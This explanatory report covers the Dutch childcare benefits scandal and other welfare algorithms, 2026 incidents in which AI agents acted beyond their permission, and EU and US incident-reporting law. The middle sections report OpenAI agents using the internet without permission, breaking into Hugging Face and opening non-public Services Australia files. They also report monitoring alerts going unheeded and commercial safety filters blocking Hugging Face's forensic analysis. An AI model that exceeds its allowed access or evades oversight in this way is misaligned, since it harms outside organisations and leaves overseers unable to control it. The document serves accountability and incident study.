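The people who raised the alarm knew of more than one family's case. At the end of 2016, a childminder agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official had a spreadsheet listing parents' second nationalities. At a daycare centre in Almere, half of the parents had lost their benefit, and nearly all of those parents were of foreign origin. NL Times describes both complaints, which the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw had reported.

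| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The deputy national ombudsman questions the nationality indicator |
| April 2017 | The data protection authority receives a complaint about nationality records |
| July 2017 | The tax authority denies selecting parents by nationality |
| August 2017 | The ombudsman criticises the harsh treatment of 232 families |
| 2018 | The scandal becomes public |
| April 2019 | The head of the benefits office concedes that the denial was wrong or incomplete |
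| November 2019 | The office stops running the model |
| July 2020 | Its managers end the model's use for good, and the authority publishes its findings |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary inquiry reports an "unprecedented injustice" |

The April 2017 complaint was partly mistaken about the model. It correctly alleged that officials recorded second nationalities, and it raised the suspicion that nationality also affected who faced checks. The model never used second nationalities, but the complaint still led investigators to the right office, and they found the model's indicator for Dutch citizenship. A finding was published 39 months after the complaint, and the tax authority's denial stood uncorrected for 21 of those months.

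The deputy ombudsman gave the earliest warning in 2013, concluding after the benefits office explained the indicator that the rules did not discriminate by design but might do so in practice. The warning does not seem to have prompted anyone to measure whether they did. The ombudsman's 2017 report was not binding, and the government ignored it.

Parents, lawyers, whistle-blowers, journalists and members of parliament all pressed the government, but none had the power to switch off the model. The office stopped using it in November 2019 because it needed the staff who checked the model's selections to handle a growing backlog of objections and complaints.

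The office's management team made the decision permanent in July 2020 because the office had not properly described the model's privacy risks, as data protection law required. The office finished the missing assessment in March 2021, eight months after it had given up the model. Parliament got a full description even later. In October 2021, the day after Amnesty International published its report, opposition member Renske Leijten demanded the model's publication. The ministry released more than 70 documents a month later.

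### SyRI and people who could not know

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a separate Dutch system for finding fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It linked records from several public bodies, in up to 17 categories of data, and looked for discrepancies. When a risk model flagged someone, the inspectorate could submit a risk report on them. The report could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could learn of it on request.

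On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The judges accepted that the state had a pressing need to combat fraud, but they objected to the lack of safeguards, and secrecy was a large part of the problem. The law required the government to announce each project in its official gazette, but not to tell people that it had processed their data or that a risk report on them existed. Anyone could ask whether the register held a report on them, but people who didn't suspect one would find out only if an investigation followed, and not every report led to one.

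The state refused to publish the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. This is a fair concern about the indicators but a much weaker reason for never telling someone about a risk report, since a short notice after the investigation would reveal nothing about how the model works. The refusal also damaged the state's case, because its lawyers described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared facts and did not learn, and The Hague District Court said it could not check this without seeing the model. Human Rights Watch (2020) concluded that without such information people under suspicion could hardly challenge a decision to investigate them.

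A group of organisations brought the case, supported by the trade union FNV. They could challenge the law without showing that SyRI had wrongly flagged any particular person, which was the only practical route because nobody outside government knew who was on the list. Rotterdam and other cities stopped using SyRI in 2019, before the ruling, under pressure from the lawsuit, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. The government did not appeal. The court could strike down SyRI for lacking safeguards, but it couldn't measure the errors of a model it hadn't seen, so the ruling left open how often SyRI had been wrong.

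### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

From 2021, Amsterdam tried to show that a welfare model could be both fair and useful. Its Smart Check model picked out applications for social assistance that might need further investigation. The city's entry in the national algorithm register said that the model used 15 pieces of data, had learned from past applications, and sent flagged applications to an employee for checking. The entry was public, but applicants had to know that the register existed to find it. Parents had no such entry to read about the childcare model in 2013.

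The city tested the model for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality before using it on real applications. It found bias and revised the model. It also consulted the Participation Council, a citizens' panel on work and income, which advised on the model's design and use, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). The city then ran a pilot on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city dropped the project, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, writes that the city found the system neither fair nor effective.

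Revising a model to correct one bias can create another. Suppose staff have time for 100 investigations a month and the model sends them 60 foreign applicants and 40 Dutch ones. The city adjusts it to send 50 of each. Ten more Dutch applicants now face an investigation, and if most of the Dutch applicants just below the old cut-off are women, the share of women among those investigated rises.

Small tests can also miss a bias. Suppose the model wrongly flags 30% of women and 24% of men whose applications are in order. With 500 women and 500 men in the test, the six-point gap is about twice the typical variation due to chance (2.8 points), so the city would probably notice it. With 100 of each, chance alone typically produces a gap of 6.3 points, so the city couldn't distinguish the bias from chance. Testing for bias against smaller groups, such as women from one country, requires even more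 applicants. Staff also have to investigate some applicants the model didn't flag to learn how many of them had done nothing wrong.

Amsterdam's safeguards arguably worked. The city looked for bias, limited the first live use to a pilot, checked the results and stopped. The benefits office, by contrast, had run its model for more than six years before it properly examined whom the model selected. According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam also responded to a public records request by releasing several versions of its model and data on its results, so outsiders could examine the failure.

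On the other reading, the city should never have started. It spent a lot of time and money on a tool it could not use, and the people in the pilot were real applicants who needed welfare. The council had influence through consultation, but the city made the decisions. The tool was trained on old applications, which reflected earlier officials' judgments about who needed investigating. The childcare scandal had already shown the risk of this. In 2021 Amnesty International had called for a ban on self-learning algorithms in public decisions that affect people's rights, and a government that followed this advice would probably not have built Smart Check.

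The safeguards prevented wider harm, but that doesn't mean the project was worth attempting. That depends on what else the city could have done with the money, such as helping applicants fill in their forms correctly. The next city considering such a project has more reason not to start, because Amsterdam took unusual care and still failed.

### Compensation and the algorithms still in use

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021 it had paid 19,000 of the 42,000 parents who had come forward. Some of the others faced waiting years because the procedure was complicated and politicians kept changing its terms. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered no effective remedy for the discrimination itself.

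The data protection authority could punish the tax authority only after the event. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly because inspectors had kept records of second nationalities and used them to decide whom to investigate (DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021)). In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022)).

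In September 2021 the benefits office also began a small trial on 500 applications for rent benefit, using fixed rules instead of learned weights to select files. One rule flagged applications in which the rent had changed three times in quick succession, which might mean that the tenant didn't know which figure to enter. The caseworker knew why the system had picked the file and told the applicant. An applicant who knows the reason can correct a mistake at once or explain that there is none. If many applicants give the same explanation, the office learns that the rule is faulty. The office also decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect applications.

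General rules changed more slowly. The government's main tools in 2021, including a human rights assessment for algorithms and guidance on discrimination, were voluntary. The data protection authority complained in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms since the parliamentary inquiry, as DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports. In July 2025 the authority sent the finance ministry the results of an investigation into another tax database, the Risk Analysis Model, and six similar systems, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025).

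That October, the news site Follow the Money reported that the regulator considered more than 50 of the tax authority's algorithms illegal. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. About half of the algorithms, some of which select tax returns for checking, lacked a proper justification. The tax authority called the conclusion exaggerated because the regulator had only questioned in writing whether the algorithms complied with the law. To settle the matter, the tax authority would have to show why it needs each algorithm. In 2020, the benefits office had been unable to show why it needed to use nationality.

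## AI agents in 2026 and the outsiders who learned late

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions, such as searching websites or editing files, instead of only writing an answer. Its mistakes can affect organisations that never chose to use it. Dutch parents did not know that a model had scored them, but they knew which office had delayed their money. An organisation whose files an agent has opened may not know which company to complain to, or even that anything has happened.

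### The engineer at Meta knew it was a bot

In March 2026, one of Meta's internal AI agents posted wrong advice. An engineer followed it, and for almost two hours employees could see data they weren't authorised to access. The agent, the engineer and those employees were all inside Meta, so the company could close the access without waiting for anyone outside.

Meta said the engineer knew the advice came from a bot. Like most of the physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, the engineer knew the source but missed the error. A company could require a second person to approve any change that could expose data, whether a person or a bot suggested it. One incident is weak evidence of how often engineers trust agents too much, because bad advice that an engineer rejects causes no incident.

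### Hugging Face finds an attacker it can't name

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to a test of their hacking skills. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
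| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes an internal server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement |
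| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | After a third alert, OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, using software in which a language model sorts security alerts. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

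OpenAI received its first formal alert two weeks before the attack. The responders on 27 June traced the activity to the right test, so detection and diagnosis both worked, but the on-call staff decided not to order a stop. After the second alert, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing within two days. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see how significant the agents' actions were. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

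OpenAI's message of 17 July shows how little the company understood at that point. Hugging Face had just described an attack by a swarm of autonomous agents, apparently built on software for security research. Although OpenAI had been running a swarm of agents on a security test, its message presented the company as a possible victim.

### What each side's logs can show

Hugging Face had good evidence of the attack in a log of more than 17,000 events, and language models helped it reconstruct what happened in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

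Hugging Face wrote on 16 July, "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company had still not publicly attributed the attack four days later. An organisation under attack can log what reaches its systems, but it needs the provider's log to see what the agent was doing and why.

| Question | Log of the organisation affected | Provider's log |
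|---|---|---|
| Which files did the visitor open, and when? | Yes | Usually |
| Was the visitor a person or software? | Sometimes, from the speed and number of actions | Yes |
| Which company's model was it? | Rarely | Yes |
| What task had someone given it? | No | Yes |
| Did it enter other organisations' systems? | No | Yes |

A network address doesn't establish who is responsible for the traffic. Suppose a clinic's website receives 400 strange requests from a rented computer in a data centre. They could come from a criminal, a student or an AI company's test. The clinic can ask the data centre's owner who rented the computer, but the owner may refuse to say, and the customer may only have been relaying someone else's traffic.

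On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack by comparing records. Responders at OpenAI found Hugging Face's data among files that the agents had saved, and some of it matched what Hugging Face knew the attacker had taken. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The name alone could have meant that the same attacker had broken into OpenAI, and only OpenAI could check whether one of its own tests had sent the traffic.

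Providers could make tracing easier by having their agents identify themselves in every web request, as many search engine crawlers already do. This would help a site owner trace an agent that was behaving normally, but it would help less if the agent's traffic passed through another company's computers, because the label might not reach the site.

### Who ordered the stops at OpenAI

The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours later. On 20 July OpenAI blocked further runs of the test. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the same family of research models had stopped, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. On 25 July the company halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack, and of models derived from it.

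OpenAI's report says that "incident responders" made the first stop. It attributes the wider stops to the company without naming who ordered them, and says that executives received regular updates. Its improvement plan includes clarifying who has the authority to pause activity, notify affected parties and approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear in July.

Two bodies inside OpenAI review such matters. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, makes recommendations to management, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) said this committee would oversee the review of the incident. The August report doesn't say that either body ordered the test stopped. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not end the test that kept producing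 them.

Outside investigators examined only part of these events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. That period includes the attack but not the 27 June decision to let the test continue or any of the stops after 19 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of those decisions.

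Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study.

### 84 days before an email to Services Australia

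Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on the agency's statistics website. Nobody at the agency noticed. OpenAI found the incident when it reviewed its past tests after the attack on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's ability to detect an intruder indirectly helped Services Australia.

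The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which describes almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

| Date | Days since access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 0 | The agent opens non-public files |
| By 12 August | 55 | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
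| 11 September | 85 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | 89 | Staff confirm the weakness, and executives take the website offline |
| 17 September | 91 | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | 93 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |

The widely quoted gap of 84 days mixes an American date with an Australian one. The agent opened the files early on 19 June, Australian time, so the gap was 83 days.

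Detection took 55 of the 84 days. For the other 29, OpenAI knew about the incident but had not told the agency. The company said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking is reasonable, since a false report wastes the recipient's time, but the delay also kept the agency from starting to check its own logs and repair its website.

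Nobody then read the email for almost 36 hours. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports. A real warning sent there was therefore easy to overlook, as with a sepsis alert that is usually wrong. A phone call to the agency's security chief would probably have been faster.

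Executives closed the website the same day staff confirmed the weakness. They rated the incident low impact because there was no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Other parts of government heard later. On 19 September, when the website had been offline for four days, a ministerial aide suggested consulting the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts.

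### What OpenAI has promised

On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *Misalignment* here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets for publication.

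| Type of case | Target |
|---|---|
| Ready to publish | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Complex, including cases that may require notice to outsiders | No fixed date |

The fixed targets therefore leave out the cases that matter most to outsiders. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). When a case on that track affects a third party, the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. It released six reports with the framework, but none covered Services Australia, which it had emailed six days earlier.

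It makes sense to delay publication, because announcing a weakness before the owner has repaired it invites other attackers, but a private message to the owner doesn't carry that risk. If OpenAI had applied its 12-day target to a private notice, starting on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 28 August, 13 days before it did.

At the hearing, Kwon went further and promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident, then work through the facts with them. He said the company now monitors models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A notice sent 48 hours after 12 August would still have reached Services Australia 57 days after the agent opened its files. Detecting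 incidents sooner could therefore save more time than sending notices sooner, but New South Wales is a single case, and the evidence for it is OpenAI's own statement.

OpenAI's search for older incidents goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The search covers about 50 petabytes of data, and Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on it. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Not every notice necessarily indicates a break-in, because some recipients may decide that the agent saw only public information.

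OpenAI lets each organisation decide whether and when to go public, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian article based on BBC reporting. This gives organisations time for repairs, but people whose data is involved may have to wait for both OpenAI and the organisation before they hear anything. Gândul also reports at least 53 incidents in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and sent it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company admitted that using the data this way was not appropriate.

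All these promises depend on a company reporting on itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about another incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation. OpenAI argued that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, but The Next Web points out that OpenAI had already signed a European code with reporting deadlines.

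Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. The Australian government has since used the case to argue for AI safety legislation in 2027. On 23 November, Gallagher released the emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. In a message sent on 18 September, the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement".

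## Who must report a failure under European and American law

OpenAI decided for itself when to tell Services Australia that an agent had opened its files, but some laws require companies to report failures. The European Union's AI Act sets out who must monitor certain AI systems, who must stop them and who must report a death, although most of these duties don't apply yet. American law has required reports about medical devices for decades, and researchers have studied what those reports show about devices that contain AI.

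### From the stop button to the regulator

The AI Act places most of these duties on providers and deployers of *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications. Annex I lists product-safety laws. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The European Commission's introduction to the law, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Many hospital models that help with diagnosis also belong to this second group.

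Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can spot faults, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. *Article 26*, published online by the European Commission, requires a deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who needs a manager's permission to press the stop button arguably lacks that authority.

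Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale. A guide to this work from Spain's AI regulator, summarised in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, recommends regular accuracy tests, training for the people who supervise the system, and software that records indicators and raises alerts automatically. Some of the data must come from deployers, because a provider can't see, for example, whether patients its model cleared later fell ill.

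The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would be long enough for a fault like the one at Services Australia, which took 55 days to find, but could be too short for a complaint like the one about Dutch nationality records, which led to a published finding only after 39 months.

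Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and tell the deployers. It must also report *serious incidents* to the authority in the country where they happened. The European Commission's *Article 73*, a copy of the law as it stood in July 2026, gives the deadlines for these reports.

| What the system led to, directly or indirectly | Latest report |
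|---|---|
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a *widespread infringement*, an unlawful act that harms or is likely to harm the collective interests of people in several countries. All these periods start when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer learns of the incident. The provider must report before the deadline if it establishes earlier that its system probably played a part.

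A provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. Rules like this remove much of the excuse for delays such as the 29 days OpenAI spent checking facts before it emailed Services Australia.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers needed were late. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) sets the new dates.

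| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with a chatbot (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can recognise it (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Human oversight, corrective action and deployers' duties (Articles 14, 20 and 26) for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for medical devices and other products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

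The EU did not postpone the chapter containing its rules on monitoring after sale, incident reports and the right to an explanation (Articles 72, 73 and 86), so on paper they have applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the article that defines which systems are high-risk. It is therefore hard to see how an authority could enforce the rules before that article's later dates.

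The rules will cover a high-risk system that was in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital could keep using an unchanged model, such as version 1 of Epic's sepsis software, without these duties ever applying. A provider that substantially improved the same model would take on the duties, which gives it a reason to leave a weak model alone. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A welfare office that already scores applicants could therefore have more than three years before this law requires it to tell them about the scoring.

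Providers also lack final guidance on what to report. The AI Act required the Commission to publish guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the EU adopted the July 2026 amendment, described the final version as still unpublished, and none seems to have appeared since. Several countries also had not yet appointed all the authorities that would supervise AI systems.

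### A missed blood clot

An invented case shows how the reporting chain would work once every duty applies. A hospital uses a model that checks chest scans for blood clots in the lungs. On Thursday 1 March 2029 it marks a patient's scan as clear, and the doctor on duty sends him home. He dies the next day. On Monday 5 March a radiologist reviewing the death opens the scan, sees a clot and finds the model's wrong result in the log.

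The hospital must tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report. The law doesn't define how long it should keep trying, but according to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance would have the hospital take over after 24 hours without an answer.

The provider must report as soon as it suspects that its model contributed to the death, and by 15 March at the latest. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, so it could act as late as 22 March, nearly three weeks after the death. Only the hospital can prevent another missed clot on 5 March, by suspending the model or having a radiologist read every scan without it.

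| Who | What they can stop |
|---|---|
| Doctor or radiologist | Reliance on the model for the patient in front of them |
| Hospital | All use of the model in its own wards |
| Provider | Sale and use everywhere, by disabling, withdrawing or recalling the model |
| Authority | Sale and use in its country, by ordering a withdrawal or recall |

The patient's family can complain but can't stop anything.

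The provider will want to repair the model quickly, but a repair can destroy evidence. Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the cause. If an engineer retrained the model on 6 March and overwrote the old version, it might be impossible to find out why the model had missed the clot. Keeping a copy of the old version would avoid most of this conflict and would also allow a rollback if the new version turned out to be worse.

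It is less clear whether one missed clot is a failure. Suppose the provider's instructions state that the model finds 95% of clots, and the hospital sees 200 patients with clots a year. The model will miss about ten of them even when it works as promised. The legal test is whether an incident or malfunction led to the death, and two hospitals could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same scan. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a 2024 paper, says a key problem is that the threshold for a serious incident is hard to apply uniformly.

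### When the model is a medical device

A model that looks for blood clots is a medical device. For such devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. The manufacturer instead reports a death to the national authority for devices, under the Medical Devices Regulation.

The deadline for a death is again ten days, but it runs from the day the manufacturer learns of the incident, so it doesn't start if the hospital says nothing. Under the regulation, EU countries should encourage doctors and patients to report suspected incidents, but hospitals don't have to report them unless their country's own rules require it. The AI Act's duty to tell the provider would fill this gap from August 2028.

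Unlike the AI Act, device law also covers faults that might have led to death or serious harm. If the radiologist had found the clot an hour after the scan and the patient had lived, the manufacturer might still have had to report the fault. Device law already applies, so the postponement of the AI Act matters less for a death like this one than it would seem from the new dates.

Some cases will require two reports. For example, if the investigation finds that the model misses clots in women twice as often as in men, the possible discrimination may require a report under the AI Act, in addition to the report of the death to the device authority. The AI Act report goes to an authority that each country chooses, which must pass it on to the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

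The July amendment allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, suggest that the same monitoring records can serve both laws. They also propose a chart dividing tasks between the hospital and the supplier, and a list of actions to take when a performance measure crosses a limit. Nobody has yet validated these templates in practice.

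### What the patient's family would learn

The family might never be told that a model had analyzed the scan. From December 2027, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses in Annex III. This duty doesn't cover a model that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Nor does the right to an explanation in Article 86, which lets people ask what part an AI system played in a decision that seriously affected them. Other laws, such as those on medical records, may help the family, but only if they know what to ask for.

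Annex III includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, so a patient whom a model placed at the back of the queue would have a right to know. The boundary oddly excludes a patient whose scan a model wrongly cleared, although that error may be harder for him to notice.

The same rules would have helped Dutch parents more. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether someone qualifies for benefits, so a similar model would probably require a notice if the rules were in force today. A parent who received the notice could have asked how the model affected a decision to reclaim her benefit. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automatic, but the deployer must have based it on the system's output. The office could argue that it didn't, because the model only chose which files to check and a caseworker made the decision.

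Article 50, which already applies, requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. It probably doesn't cover an AI-drafted reply that a doctor checks and sends, because the patient is corresponding with the doctor. A separate duty requires AI-generated text to be marked, but the mark is meant for software to read, and the patient would not necessarily see it. California's AB 3030 addresses clinical messages more directly but exempts those a professional has reviewed.

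### Who reports to the FDA

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. Under its rules, some people must report failures, while others are only invited to.

| Who | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
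| Hospital or nursing home | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Serious injuries | Manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Doctor, nurse, patient or relative | Any suspected problem | FDA | None, because reporting is voluntary |

Harm must be reported if the device may have caused or contributed to it, even without proof that it did. If the missed clot had happened in Ohio, the hospital would have had until 19 March to report the death and the manufacturer until 4 April. American manufacturers therefore have longer to report than European ones, but American hospitals have a clear national duty of their own. A hospital doesn't have to report a malfunction that harmed nobody, so the FDA may learn of a near miss only if a member of staff reports it voluntarily or the manufacturer hears of it and reports it.

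In 2016 Congress excluded some hospital software from these rules. The exclusion covers certain programs that advise clinicians, as long as the clinician can independently review the reasons for the advice. If one of these programs fails, no one has to file a device report.

The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, where researchers can look up a growing number of AI devices. Afdideh and colleagues put the number with FDA clearance or authorisation at more than 1,500 by June 2026.

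### What the database can show about AI

In the largest review of MAUDE reports on AI devices, Babic and colleagues found only 943 adverse events across 823 devices between 2010 and 2023, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). That is just over one event per device in up to 14 years. The devices may have been very safe, or staff may not have known that the software was involved when something went wrong. The number of reports isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and Babic and colleagues concluded that the system was "insufficient" for judging the safety and effectiveness of AI devices.

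Missing detail makes many individual reports hard to use. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that contain AI. They judged that AI may have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%), while another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. Depending on how many of the unclear cases involved AI, the share could be anywhere from 25% to 60%. A regulator deciding whether AI devices need closer attention would want a narrower range.

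A report about an AI device may also concern something other than a wrong prediction. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 events from 2015 to 2021 and traced 82% of them to problems with the device's input data. For example, a scanner might produce a poor image before any model processes it. Mistakes in using the devices accounted for only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to harm someone. Searching only for faulty models would miss both kinds of problem.

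Drift is even harder to report. Afdideh and colleagues stress that a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event, so it doesn't belong in the database until a particular patient comes to harm and someone links the harm to the device. European device law goes a little further. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of a device's risks and benefits, but someone first has to recognise and record those incidents.

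### Injuries during sinus surgery

The limits of the database matter most when reports suggest a pattern. A February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room*, covered the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the software.

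In the about three years that TruDi was on sale before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases the system allegedly misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients had strokes after damage to an artery and have sued, claiming the AI contributed to their injuries.

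Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injury. It said the reports showed only that surgeons had used TruDi in operations where something went wrong. Reuters also cautioned that the reports to the FDA were unconfirmed and not designed to establish causes.

Integra is right that a device report can't prove either its case or its critics' case. The rise from eight reports to more than 100 is large, but the second period was longer, and hospitals may have used TruDi in many more operations. Comparing the two periods requires the number of reports per operation, just as the sepsis alerts in spring 2020 had to be divided by the number of patients. The database doesn't contain the number of operations, so the ones used here are invented. If surgeons performed 2,000 operations in the first period and 25,000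 in the second, the rate would be 4 reports per 1,000 operations in both. If they performed only 5,000 in the second, the rate would have risen to 20 per 1,000.

The reports justify an investigation, but even a true rise would not show whether AI was to blame. Acclarent could have changed other parts of the software in the same release, and a surgeon can't tell from a misplaced marker on the screen which part of the program put it there. To find out, the company could replay the records of an operation through the software with and without the AI component and compare the results.

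### Incidents at the developers of the largest models

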